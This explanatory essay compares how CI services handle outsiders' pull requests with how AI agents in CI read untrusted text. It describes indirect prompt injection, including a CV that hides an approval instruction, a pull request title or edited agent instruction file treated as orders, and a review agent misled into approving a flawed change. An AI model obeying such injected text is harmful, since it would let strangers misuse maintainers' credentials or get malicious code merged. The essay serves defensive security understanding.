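# What build systems' experience with outsiders' code teaches about AI agents that read untrusted text

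## What do build systems and AI agents have in common?

Continuous integration (CI) systems automatically build and test each proposed change to a software project. Public projects accept proposals from anyone, so their CI systems routinely run strangers' code. The operators of these systems have learned, often through break-ins, which ways of separating trusted from untrusted material work. AI agents are language models that can use tools, for example to run commands or post comments. They face a similar problem because they read strangers' text while holding someone else's permissions, and many now do so inside CI systems.

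### How a stranger's change reaches the tests

GitHub, a code-hosting service, stores a project's files and their history in a repository. Only the project's maintainers can change the repository directly, so an outsider works in a fork. GitHub's *About forks* defines this as a copy that the outsider owns and that stays connected to the original. When the work is ready, the outsider opens a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers may merge or refuse. A pull request contains prose as well as code, since GitHub's *Contributing to a project* tells newcomers to add a title and a description so that the owner can judge whether the change is worth having.

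Opening a pull request is an event, and an event can trigger a workflow, a file in the project that tells the CI system what to run and when. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI system, workflow files sit in a reserved folder in the repository. A runner is the machine that executes the workflow. GitHub supplies a new virtual machine for each run, and a project can also provide its own machines.

Workflow files are part of the project, so an outsider can edit them like any other file. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that for an ordinary pull request, the system takes the workflow file from the merge commit, a trial combination of the project and the proposed change. So someone without permission to change the project can write the instructions for the machine that tests the proposed change.

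What that person could do with the machine depends on what else is on it. A secret is a password, key or token that the CI system can pass to a workflow, for instance to upload a finished release. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read only the secrets it explicitly includes. GitHub also redacts secrets in the logs but warns that redaction is not guaranteed, so it is safer for a project to keep a secret out of a run than to rely on redaction.

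GitHub also creates an access token automatically at the start of every job. The token works only for the job's repository and expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. A read-only token lets the job read the project, while one with write permission may also let it change files, apply labels or post comments in the project's name.

The Apache Software Foundation, which houses many open-source projects, gives its developers a list of what they are protecting: the keys that sign releases, the main branch (which nobody should be able to alter without review) and any credentials for outside services. The source code is not on the list because everyone can already read it in a public project.

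### Why the tests run before anyone has read the change

Projects mostly prefer to run tests on a pull request before a maintainer reads it. GitHub's *Continuous integration* describes this order as normal. The tests run, the results appear in the pull request, and a change that passes is ready for a team member to review. The checks may cover style, security and how much of the code the tests exercise, as well as whether the program still works. If a change breaks the build, the contributor learns this from the test results before a volunteer has spent time reviewing it.

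A test is a program, so a maintainer who wants to know whether a stranger's change works has to run the stranger's code somewhere. GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's security research group, points out that a pull request by definition supplies code to whatever build and test logic a project has. That code can enter through the tests, the build scripts, or the packages that the project installs before the build begins.

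The Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* calls what a careless project ends up offering "remote code execution as a service". Remote code execution is the ability to run one's own programs on somebody else's machine. An attacker ordinarily has to break in to get this ability, but a CI system provides it on purpose.

GitHub's answer was to let outsiders' code run with restricted access. Workflows for pull requests from forks of public repositories get a read-only token and no secrets. GitHub (2020) explained this rule as a protection against malicious users, but acknowledged that it had made simple tasks such as labelling or commenting on a pull request very difficult, since both need write permission. The same announcement introduced pull_request_target, a trigger that responds to outsiders' pull requests with the project's own secrets and permissions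 available.

The default restricted run protects the project's keys far better than it protects the host's computing resources, because the stranger's code still has a computer and, usually, a network connection. Apache's developers list attacks on other repositories and services among the risks, and GitHub has approval rules for forks to stop people from using its machines for their own purposes.

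### What an agent is, and what it reads

"Agent" is a less precise term than "runner". According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), it has no settled definition, but a workable one is a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. The programmer Simon Willison once asked people on Twitter for definitions and got 211. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on a short one for agents built on large language models (LLMs): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

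An agent works in a loop. The model produces a request for an action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces its next request, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, the harness with its instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment the agent runs in, which determines what it can reach. Anthropic adds that a well-trained model can still be exploited if the harness is badly configured or a tool allows too much. In CI, the project's maintainers make many of the choices about configuration and tool permissions when they write the workflow.

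An agent runs in a CI system as a step in a workflow. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 13,392 workflows that use AI components and described their structure in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. The maintainers write a task, such as choosing labels for a new issue (a bug report or request that anyone can post). When the workflow runs, it adds material to the task, which may include the issue's text, a pull request's description, comments, logs or the changed lines of code. The agent then works inside the runner and may inherit the workflow's token and other credentials.

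Wang and colleagues classed only 160 of the 1,033 reusable AI components they examined as agentic, meaning that the component can do things like edit files or run commands. Another 572 used a language model in a more limited way, typically to return text. The agentic components are still popular. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) report in *GitInject* that a GitHub code search in September 2026 found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. Some of those files may belong to projects that no longer run them.

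*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes an agent's input as a single stream of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The stream contains the developer's instructions, the user's requests, retrieved documents and the model's own earlier reasoning. Tags mark the role of each part, and developers train models to rank these roles. A developer's instructions outrank a user's message, and the model should treat a tool's output, such as a web page, as information rather than as instructions. The tags don't guarantee that the model will follow this ranking. Ye and colleagues found that when a passage's style and tag disagree, models often go by the style.

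Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiting system that scores applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a sentence in their CV instructing the model to approve it. The applicant doesn't have access to the system but doesn't need it, because the system will fetch and read the sentence. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it is the form that matters for an agent in a public project.

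The title of the piece refers to SQL injection, an older problem in which a value typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value separately so that the database never runs the value as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such fix at present, because a model only takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

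He would rather classify it as a "confused deputy" problem, computer security's established term for a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges gets to act on their behalf. The term fits build systems just as well. A workflow that holds a publishing key and runs a stranger's build script is a deputy, because it lets the script's author use a key that the maintainers would never have given them.

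An attacker can misdirect an AI agent with plain English, whereas taking over an ordinary script requires, as Wang and colleagues note, text that some interpreter will accept as valid code.

### Three questions to ask of any input

The same three questions apply to any input to a CI system or an AI agent: who supplied it, whether it can influence what the system does, and what authority the system has when the input arrives.

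A CI system has good information about who supplied a change. GitHub records which account opened a pull request and whether that account has write permission, and this is reliable unless somebody has stolen the account. The source of a particular file on the runner is less obvious, since the merge commit mixes the maintainers' files with the stranger's and their names don't distinguish them. An agent's model has even weaker information. The harness may have an exact record of where a passage came from, but the model receives it as a label in the text stream.

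In CI, whether an input can steer the system depends on what the workflow does with it. GitHub Security Lab considers it safe to handle a stranger's files even in a privileged workflow, so long as they remain "passive data". A workflow can compare the old and new versions or search the source for a word without letting the files influence what happens next, but building the files gives them that influence. A maintainer can easily allow this by accident, because installing a project's packages can already run scripts that the pull request controls, but a careful maintainer can avoid it. An agent can't treat files as passive data in the same way, because whatever it reads becomes part of the input from which it generates its next action.

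A run's authority varies with what triggers it. GitHub's *Compromised runners* contrasts the restricted run that a fork's pull request normally gets with runs triggered by a new issue or comment, which may have access to secrets and a token with write permission. Anyone can comment on most public projects, so a stranger's comment can trigger a run with more authority than the stranger's code would get. This made some sense when comments were only for people to read.

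Serious theft or damage generally requires a bad answer to all three questions, so a defender can work on whichever is easiest to change. GitHub's default for forks lets a stranger's code steer the run but removes the run's authority. Another option is to treat files as passive data, so that they can't steer the run.

Removing an agent's authority does not prevent judgment manipulation, in which something in the agent's input misleads it. Isbarov and colleagues include this among the attacks they test. A code review agent with no secrets and hardly any permissions can still approve a flawed change, and a maintainer who trusts its verdict will merge it.

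### An example library

Imagine that two volunteers maintain a small public software library that reads dates in different formats. Their release workflow uses a publishing key, stored as a secret, to upload new versions to the registry from which other people's programs install the library. Their CI system tests each pull request, and an AI agent reads it and writes a first review. A pull request then arrives from an account neither volunteer recognises. It contains a title, a changed test and an edited instruction file (a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that a coding agent loads as guidance from the project's owners).

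The maintainers already know that a stranger supplied the changed test and that it will steer the runner, since the runner's job is to execute it. They still need to settle what authority the run has. If it has a read-only token and no secrets, the test can do little to the project. If the publishing key is on the same machine, the test could harm everyone who installs the library. In either case, the result deserves some caution, because a pass shows only that the change meets a standard its own author helped to set.

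The pull request's title is a line of text that tells people what the change is for. It could affect the build only if a workflow pasted it into a script. But the agent reads the title in the same stream of text as the maintainers' request for a review, and the maintainers cannot be sure that the model will treat it only as a description rather than an instruction.

The maintainers have to ask who supplied the instruction file. It has no effect on the test suite, and five years ago a reviewer might have skimmed it as documentation. But the agent treats it as guidance from the project's owners, because it has the right name and is in the right folder. The owners did write the version on their main branch, but someone else wrote the version in the pull request.

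## How did build services rank contributors?

Each CI service sorts contributors, changes or files into trust tiers, each with a set amount of authority, so the two volunteers in the example don't have to decide how much authority every run gets. A project that changes no settings gets its service's default rules.

A service can base the tier on who sent the pull request, whether a maintainer has reviewed the change, or whether the file that defines the runner's steps comes from the project's own branch or a stranger's fork. When judging the sender, most services trust people who have write access to the repository. These criteria can conflict, for example when a maintainer has carefully reviewed a stranger's change but nobody has reviewed a trusted colleague's.

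The table compares six services. Travis CI is a hosted service that became popular with open-source projects in the 2010s. Organisations install Jenkins on their own machines. GitHub's row covers pull_request, the ordinary trigger for pull requests. Prow is the CI system of Kubernetes, a large project for managing software across many machines. GitLab hosts code, as GitHub does, and has CI built in. Zuul began in OpenStack, a cloud-computing project.

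| Service | What decides the tier | What the lower tier gets | Who can promote | When the promotion ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis CI | Whether the pull request comes from the project's repository or a fork | A build without the project's secrets | Maintainers, by granting write access or by sharing secrets with all forks | When maintainers withdraw the access or stop sharing |
| Jenkins, with GitHub | Whether the author has write access | A build that follows the maintainers' pipeline file | Maintainers, by granting write access | When the author loses write access |
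| GitHub's pull_request | Whether the pull request comes from a fork | A read-only token and no secrets | Nobody, for a fork of a public repository | Does not arise |
| Prow | Membership of the organisation, or a member's approval | No tests | A member, with an "ok-to-test" comment | When the pull request closes |
| GitLab | Which project the pipeline runs in | A pipeline in the fork, with the fork's own resources | A member of the parent project, by running the pipeline there | When that pipeline ends |
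| Zuul | Where the job's definition is, and whether the change has passed review | Tests without the project's secrets | Reviewers | When the change no longer meets the review rule |

### Write access as the mark of trust

Until June 2013, Travis CI withheld secrets from all pull requests. Sarnacki (2013) explained in *Secure Environment Variables Now Available in Pull Requests* that an attacker could otherwise submit one that printed every secret in the build log. This inconvenienced maintainers who used pull requests within their own project, so Travis CI started supplying secrets to pull requests that came from the same repository they proposed to change. Travis CI's *Build Pull Requests* calls these "internal pull requests" and describes them as trustworthy because only people with write access can send them.

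So Travis CI uses the branch's location to infer what kind of person sent it. Outsiders can't easily fake the location, because they would need write access to put a branch in the repository. But a maintainer who works from a fork gets the same treatment as a stranger. Outsiders' changes also get less testing, because tests that need a secret, for example to log in to a paid browser-testing service, can't run on a fork's pull request. Travis CI advises projects to skip those tests on pull requests from forks.

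Since March 2022, maintainers have been able to turn on a setting that shares a repository's secrets with pull requests from forks. It is off by default. When it is on, it applies to everyone who can fork the repository, which for a public project means everyone with an account. To share secrets with only one regular contributor, maintainers have to give that person write access.

GitHub makes nearly the same distinction. Its restrictions apply to every pull_request run from a fork of a public repository, whoever owns the fork. A maintainer can approve a waiting run, but approval doesn't give it access to any more secrets. GitHub places much more trust in runs triggered by a push, which adds commits directly to the repository, because only collaborators can push.

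For years, GitHub gave its tiers very different levels of access. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, recalls that workflows not subject to the fork restrictions originally received a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. In February 2023, GitHub made the default token read-only for new organisations and repositories, but older ones had to opt in.

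Heroku, a company that hosts applications, chose a stricter rule for its CI product. It stopped automatically creating test runs for pull requests from public forks, while still creating them for private forks and branches within a repository (Heroku, 2017). This protects computing resources as well as secrets, but maintainers no longer get automatic test results for outsiders' changes.

### The Travis CI leak of 2021

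In September 2021 Travis CI broke its own rule by passing secrets to builds of pull requests from forks. According to Becker (2021), in *Travis CI Security Incident*, a core developer at conda-forge, a volunteer community project that builds and distributes software packages, found on 9 September that these builds were uploading packages to the project's channel. Uploading requires a token, which the builds should not have had. Based on the project's logs, Travis CI had apparently been passing secrets to forks' builds since about 3 September.

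The vulnerability's record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2021-41077* (2021), covers builds from 3 to 10 September. During those eight days, anyone who forked a public repository could have obtained its signing keys, access credentials or API tokens by having a build print certain files. According to the record, customers' configuration files did not call for this sharing. The maintainers had followed the rules, but the service failed to enforce them.

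Travis CI announced that it had started applying patches on 3 September and had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. That date is hard to reconcile with the other two accounts, in which the leak began on about the same day and continued for a week. In its bulletin, the company also reminded customers that everyone should replace their secrets regularly. As The Register (2021) pointed out, the bulletin didn't include the CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track a flaw. A maintainer could easily have taken the notice for routine advice.

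conda-forge switched off all its Travis CI builds, replaced its tokens and marked as broken any package that had come from a pull request. Becker knew of no actual attack on the project, but was "not completely sure" that the team had found every affected package. The project's division of its credentials limited the possible damage. Each package's repository had its own token, and only about 70 of these leaked. A separate token controlled the main channel, from which users install packages, and the forks' builds never received it.

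### Whose instructions the runner follows

Jenkins takes its build instructions from the Jenkinsfile, a file in the project that a pull request can change. CloudBees, which sells a commercial version of Jenkins, explains in *Why Jenkinsfile changes Are Not Reflected in PR Build* that Jenkins checks with GitHub whether the pull request's author has permission to push to the original repository. If so, Jenkins uses the author's Jenkinsfile. Otherwise it uses the Jenkinsfile from the branch that the pull request would change, but still builds the rest of the proposed code.

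Jenkins has maintainers write the build instructions and relies on them to make those instructions safe to run on a stranger's code. GitHub's pull_request design does the reverse, letting a stranger write the instructions but limiting what those instructions can do. Maintainers of the example library have a similar choice, since the review agent could load the instruction file from either the main branch or the pull request.

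A Jenkinsfile can request credentials, and it can also contain the settings that confine a pull request's build. Jenkins' *Support a trusted list of fork authors in GitHub Branch Source Plugin* quotes the official explanation that the trust policy exists to stop a malicious pull request from removing those protections. For forks, administrators can have Jenkins trust nobody, everybody, people with write permission, or "contributors". The last label is misleading because, as Jenkins' *Trust level "Contributors" is ambiguous, should be called "Collaborators" instead* points out, it covers only people whom the maintainers have explicitly added to the repository, not everyone who has contributed.

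Many users also mistakenly thought "untrusted" meant that Jenkins wouldn't build the pull request at all. A user from Keybase, which made encrypted messaging software, reported that Jenkins had built a pull request from a random account even though the policy trusted only people with write access. Schwarz, in *Misleading documentation for permissions*, complained that the wording suggested a block when the setting only replaced the pull request's Jenkinsfile with the original. Schwarz warned that an attacker could instead change another file that the original Jenkinsfile calls.

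Robert Patrick reported in Jenkins' *Block PRs from forks from untrusted users* that attackers had sent his organisation malicious pull requests. The pull requests left the Jenkinsfile alone but altered the files that tell Maven, a build tool for Java, how to build the project. The builds then downloaded and ran a rogue script. Patrick wasn't allowed to disclose what damage it did.

In the discussion that followed, Jesse Glick, a Jenkins maintainer, explained that Jenkins' restriction stops an outsider from using the Jenkinsfile to fetch secrets. The rest of the design assumes that the build itself may be hostile and runs on an isolated machine, where it "could waste time but not do much else". Patrick objected that if a Jenkinsfile starts Maven while credentials are available, a modified build file can take them. Glick agreed and said this is why nobody should run Maven that way except on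 the project's own branches.

Both of them were right, but Glick's answer requires maintainers to know that the service protects only one file and that the stranger still controls every other file in the build. Glick accepted that some projects had not been set up with this threat in mind and that Jenkins ought to offer something easier to secure. Another user in the discussion, Brian Murrell, had stopped accepting anything from forks. Contributors had to work inside the organisation instead, and its repository had grown to nearly a thousand branches.

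Jenkins lets maintainers protect more than the Jenkinsfile. Jenkins' *Class ReadTrustedStep* documents a command that reads a file for the pipeline but fails if an untrusted change has modified it. This works for a settings file that the pipeline reads directly. It can't protect the files that Maven opens itself, and a project that froze all of those could no longer test changes to its build.

Even the protection of the pipeline's own instructions has had gaps. OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, records that older versions of one plugin did not extend this protection to shared code that a pipeline loaded from the same repository and branch. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-28152*, the default trust policy for projects on Bitbucket Server, another code host, wrongly accepted Jenkinsfile changes from some people without write access. The plugin's developers have since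 corrected that policy.

### What a review can unlock

A service that ranks only people has no good way to handle a stranger's useful change. If an outsider improves a Jenkinsfile, Jenkins tests the old version, and the maintainers must merge the new one or resubmit it under their own names to find out whether it works. An unresolved Jenkins feature request proposed trusting a specific version of a change once a maintainer had approved it. CloudBees suggests giving the author write access, which is simpler but grants a lot of authority for one test.

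Prow starts tests automatically if a pull request's author belongs to the project's GitHub organisation. Otherwise it marks the pull request as needing approval and waits until a member comments "/ok-to-test". The approval covers later commits to that pull request, but the author needs a new approval for the next one. A member who approves a harmless first version therefore also clears any later version for testing before seeing it.

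On GitLab, an outsider's pipeline normally runs in the outsider's own fork, using the fork's configuration, variables and machines, so the parent project faces little risk. A member of the parent project can choose to run the pipeline there instead. The pipeline then has the parent's variables and resources and the member's permissions, but it still follows the configuration file from the outsider's fork, so reviewing the outsider's changes beforehand is very important. This choice applies to only one pipeline, and the outsider's next commit runs in the fork again.

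Zuul bases trust on both review and the repository a file comes from. Its operators divide repositories into trusted "config projects", which hold the central job definitions, and "untrusted projects", which hold most of the code. Zuul tries out proposed changes to an untrusted project's job definitions right away, because those jobs run with tighter restrictions, but it never tries out changes to a config project's definitions before someone merges them. If a job defined in an untrusted project uses a secret, Zuul runs it only in a pipeline that the operators have reserved for reviewed changes. A core developer's change has to meet the same review requirement as a newcomer's.

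Zuul's rule is the strictest of the three, and it depends on what the operators count as a review. It also delays any test that needs a secret until a person has reviewed the change, which loses part of the benefit of testing changes before anyone reads them.

All these systems have to decide how much an approval covers. When Glick considered adding approvals to Jenkins, one open question was whether an approval should cover all later commits to the same pull request, or even all later pull requests from the same author. GitHub also made a choice about this in its approval rule for first-time contributors.

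### Bots and the right to run workflows

Write access usually lets a person or program both change the code and start the CI system. According to Houwing, in the early years of GitHub Actions a workflow could even approve a pull request, and its approval counted towards the project's required reviews. GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022 but still allowed it by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

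GitHub now treats some automation much like an outsider. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, if a workflow uses its automatic token to open or update a pull request, someone with write access must approve the resulting runs before they start. The workflow can avoid the wait by using a maintainer's personal access token or the token of a GitHub App, a program registered under its own identity. The same program's tier therefore depends on which credential it uses.

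In 2026 GitHub separated the two powers. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes actor rules, which let administrators list who may trigger workflows. The list can include individual users, repository roles, GitHub Apps, Dependabot (a bot that proposes dependency updates) and Copilot (GitHub's AI assistant). Event rules limit which triggers may start a run. GitHub scheduled a default block on pull_request_target in public repositories for 2 December 2026.

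Administrators keep the actor rules in GitHub's settings, outside the workflow files, and GitHub checks them before a run begins. Previously, an attacker who stole a contributor's account could edit a workflow file and GitHub would run it. Now, if an actor rule leaves out the stolen account, the attacker can still edit the file but the run doesn't start. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, reports that the feature became generally available on 17 September and that rules can now apply to a single workflow file. A team could let only a few named people run its deployment workflow while letting every contributor run the tests.

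The protection is optional, and by default everyone with write access can trigger workflows. A project that uses Copilot can use an actor rule to accept code from the agent while requiring a person to start the run. But the rule applies to the account that triggers the workflow. If Copilot makes a change after reading a stranger's issue, the actor is Copilot, regardless of who wrote the issue.

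## What did approving first-time contributors achieve?

GitHub's restrictions on forks keep a project's secrets away from strangers, but a stranger's pull request can still run code on GitHub Actions. From late 2020, people used this to mine cryptocurrency without paying for hardware or electricity, the main costs of mining. GitHub responded in April 2021 by making first-time contributors' runs wait until a maintainer approved them.

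### Mining through other people's projects

The attackers forked a project, added cryptocurrency mining to the fork's workflows and opened a pull request. Justin Perdok, a Dutch security engineer whose own projects attackers had abused, explained in The Record's *GitHub investigating crypto-mining campaign abusing its server infrastructure* that opening the pull request was enough to start the run, even if nobody accepted it. He had seen one attack start up to 100 miners, and had found an account with hundreds of malicious pull requests. A French software engineer had told GitHub about the same abuse in November 2020, but whenever GitHub suspended an account, the attackers registered another.

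The miners didn't appear to damage the projects themselves, but GitHub acknowledged that the abuse could get maintainers' accounts and legitimate pull requests blocked. Some projects acted before GitHub did. In *Locking down Github Actions*, dated 5 April 2021, Davis (2021) told the developers of Pulp, a tool for managing software packages, that Pulp's repositories would now run only selected reusable components and that Actions was off wherever nobody was using it.

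Rising cryptocurrency prices had made this kind of theft worthwhile. *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, by the small CI provider LayerCI, put the total value of cryptocurrencies at $190 billion in January 2020 and $2 trillion in April 2021. By then, according to LayerCI, attacking free services could be a profitable full-time job.

Other providers had the same problem. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* named ten affected companies. Microsoft had stopped giving open-source projects free time on its Azure Pipelines service. Travis CI and Sourcehut, a small code host, planned to end their free tiers. GitLab kept its free tier, but from 17 May 2021 new free users had to supply a valid payment card before using its shared machines.

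### GitHub's approval rule

GitHub announced two changes on 22 April 2021. It would direct penalties for abusive runs at the account that owned the fork instead of the project that received the pull request. It would also hold every workflow on a first-time contributor's pull request until someone with write access approved it.

GitHub limited each approval to the current commit, so a newcomer who updated the pull request needed new approval. Unlike Prow's rule, this prevents a newcomer from getting a harmless version approved and then replacing it with a cryptocurrency miner. Maintainers couldn't turn the rule off at first, though GitHub promised more flexibility.

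Two weeks later, GitHub (2021) released a test version of an API for approving these runs, so a program could now approve them. In July, after feedback from maintainers, GitHub added settings that control when a run needs approval.

GitHub now offers three approval settings. By default, people need approval if they have never had a commit or pull request merged into the repository. A looser setting applies only to those who are also new to GitHub. The strictest applies to everyone outside the project and its organisation, however often they have contributed. GitHub checks both the author of the pull request and the account whose action triggered the run, so a newcomer can't avoid approval by adding a commit to an established contributor's pull request. Forgejo, open-source software for hosting code, is more lenient. It treats the author as responsible for everything in the pull request, and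 if it trusts the author, it also trusts anyone else who can push to the same branch.

### Did it stop the mining?

GitHub says in its documentation that the settings limit who can run workflows in ways that "could lead to unexpected resource and compute consumption". The rule should therefore be judged first as a defence against the theft of computing time.

Requiring approval was a well-designed defense against cryptocurrency mining. A miner earned little before each virtual machine shut down, so the scheme depended on opening hundreds of pull requests that each started a machine automatically. Once a person had to approve each commit, a miner would earn nothing from pull requests that maintainers ignored. A miner could avoid the approval requirement by first getting a small fix merged into each project, but that would take more work than most of the runs were worth. GitHub has not published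 figures for mining before and after the change, so the case that it worked rests mainly on this economic argument.

The rule didn't end mining on GitHub, because miners could also run workflows from their own free accounts, without using a maintainer's project. *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes a campaign that did this on GitHub, Heroku and other services, regularly switching accounts and automating much of the work. Sysdig, the security company that found the campaign, had never seen a larger mining operation, according to TechTarget's *Cryptomining campaign abused free GitHub account trials*.

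The Record had already found gangs using free accounts on several services by May 2021, so the rule can't be blamed for pushing miners towards them. The rule closed one of the miners' two routes and mainly helped maintainers, who had risked penalties for other people's mining. GitHub still had to deal with the fake accounts.

A service can also look for mining directly. *Robbery on DevOps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposed detecting the frequent, consistent memory access typical of mining and slowing those jobs until they were no longer profitable. This would work whether the miner used a pull request or a free account, and honest newcomers wouldn't have to wait for approval.

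GitHub managed to keep Actions free for public projects. Houwing reports that they used 11.5 billion minutes of it in 2025, 35% more than the year before. Requiring approval is also still a popular way to limit the cost of running strangers' code. On 16 November 2026 Netlify, a company that builds and hosts websites, began holding previews of outsiders' pull requests to all public projects by default until a team member approves them. It had previously held them only if it detected sensitive settings in the project, according to Firerun's *Netlify Fork Deploy Previews Now Wait for Approval on Public Repos* (2026). Netlify made the change because an outsider's code can use up the team's resources even when there is nothing to steal.

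### How a newcomer stops being new

Under GitHub's default setting, a person no longer counts as a first-time contributor to a repository after one merged change. GitHub warns in its documentation that a malicious user could meet this requirement by getting a typo fix merged. A commit merged as part of someone else's pull request also counts.

Suppose a stranger corrects a spelling mistake in the example library's documentation, and the two volunteers merge the fix. They have judged only the correction, but GitHub treats the merge as a lasting approval of the person who wrote it. The next time this person sends a pull request, its workflows start immediately, even if it rewrites the whole test suite.

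This is a fairly small risk on GitHub's own runners, because the usual restrictions on forks still apply. But a project's own machine may keep files and programs between runs, and may be connected to an internal network. If a project uses such machines for public pull requests, its approval setting helps protect those files, programs and networks as well as computing time. GitHub tells these projects to follow separate security advice whichever setting they choose.

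Security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan demonstrated the danger on PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework. Because PyTorch had merged a typo fix from them, their later pull requests could run without approval, and they obtained credentials from some of PyTorch's own runners (Willison, 2024, *14th January 2024*). *A "Critical Supply Chain Attack" on the PyTorch Infrastructure Raises Concerns* also covers their work.

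The researchers recommended requiring approval for all outside collaborators. Getting a trivial fix merged then no longer exempts a contributor from approval, but regular contributors who aren't members have to wait every time. Forgejo lets a maintainer approve a single run or trust the author from then on, and the maintainer can later withdraw that trust. With GitHub's default, a maintainer who merges a typo fix may not realise that the author's future runs won't need approval. Willison thought GitHub should make it more obvious when maintainers are granting this permission.

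### The runs that never waited

The approval rule doesn't apply to workflows triggered by pull_request_target. GitHub explains that these start without approval because they run in the context of the project's own branch, which it considers trusted. So GitHub could hold the ordinary tests on a newcomer's pull request, even though they had no access to secrets, while immediately starting a workflow that did.

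Exempting pull_request_target from approval is strange if the rule is meant to protect secrets, but it makes sense if the rule is meant to protect computing time. Miners put their own instructions in the workflow file, and pull_request_target uses the project's version of that file, so their method doesn't work there. The trigger is still dangerous because the project's workflow may then run the stranger's code. A maintainer who assumed that nothing would run before they clicked the approval button was mistaken, because the project's most privileged runs started without approval.

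GitHub's default block on the trigger in public repositories closes this gap, although projects that depend on the trigger can exempt particular workflow files. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) also describes two trial blocks in November, each lasting two hours, which let maintainers find out what would break.

### The cost of a click

Maintainers began complaining within days of the April 2021 announcement. In *GitHub actions restrictions*, a post to the mailing list of the Python scientific computing library SciPy, Polat (2021) wrote that clicking through every pull request was tiring for large, active projects. Travis CI had dealt with the miners by dropping open-source projects, and Polat thought GitHub was "basically pushing the burden" onto the maintainers of such projects. Others were making similar complaints in a private feedback group.

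Gommers (2021) replied in the same discussion that approval was "a very small price to pay for free CI" and that Travis CI's near-total withdrawal had been much worse, causing "months of pain". The comparison between the two companies is hard to dispute, but approval takes more work in some projects than in others. The rule adds little work for a library with one new contributor a month, whereas maintainers of a project that attracts many newcomers have to approve their runs again after each correction. Newcomers also can't find out that a change fails the tests until a maintainer is available. If nobody approves a run within 30 days, GitHub deletes it.

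The extra work also makes careless approval more likely. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the proposed changes first, and to be especially alert to changes in the workflow folder. Maintainers usually see test results before they read a change, but now they have to read it first, so it is tempting to approve the run just to find out whether the change works. GitHub's record of who approved a run doesn't show whether that person understood the code.

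Even a careful maintainer may check for changes to workflow files but overlook test and build scripts. These scripts can run the same commands, as Robert Patrick's organisation found with its Maven files. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, advises projects to avoid running unreviewed code where possible and otherwise to run it on isolated machines without secrets. Isolation also helps when a reviewer has missed malicious code.

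Some maintainers wanted GitHub to require approval only when a pull request touched sensitive files, such as workflows and shell scripts. Polat, who relayed the proposal, doubted that this would be enough to block malicious code. The developer mheap built a tool that works similarly, checking for waiting runs every five minutes. It automatically approves runs of workflows that maintainers have listed, unless the pull request changes a workflow file or another file they have marked as dangerous.

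The tool makes sense for a project like mheap's example, the OctoPrint plugin repository, which consists mostly of plugin descriptions and has little code to run. It is much riskier for an ordinary software project, where the maintainers would have to list every file that could affect the build. They would also have to give the tool a personal access token, and so have one more credential to protect. The tool has only six stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so it isn't evidence that many projects automated their approvals. But it shows that a program can satisfy a rule that GitHub introduced so that a person would look at the contribution.

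### Judging the run instead of the person

By 2026 GitHub was more worried about attackers who weren't newcomers. It reported in July that attacks on software packages often began with a maintainer's compromised account, frequently after a phishing campaign. MITRE's catalogue includes Shai-Hulud, malicious software that spread between projects and used stolen accounts to add its own workflows. Attackers with a maintainer's account have the maintainer's history and write access, so a rule for first-time contributors doesn't apply to them.

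On 28 July 2026, GitHub began holding workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious. GitHub said it was responding to attackers who use stolen credentials to push workflows that steal more credentials. A held run doesn't start until a collaborator with write access reviews and approves it. The protection applies automatically to public repositories on github.com.

The older rule does not depend on what a run will do, so it holds a newcomer's punctuation fix for approval but lets an established contributor's malicious workflow start. The 2026 measure can stop that workflow even when it comes from a maintainer's account, but it requires GitHub to make a much harder judgement. GitHub can look up whether someone has had a commit merged, but it can only estimate whether a workflow is malicious, and attackers will try to make theirs look ordinary.

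Maintainers can't easily tell how good the estimate is. GitHub hasn't disclosed the signals it uses or how often it expects to hold harmless runs, as TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes. Maintainers will probably give a held run more attention than another newcomer's pull request if false alarms are rare, but if they are common, maintainers may learn to approve held runs without checking them, too.

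GitHub also requires the approval to come from an authenticated web session. In 2021 it had offered an API for approving newcomers' runs, and mheap's tool relied on approving them with a token. Under the newer measure, a thief who has only a stolen token may be able to push a malicious workflow but can't approve it once GitHub holds it. A thief who has taken over the maintainer's logged-in session could still approve it.

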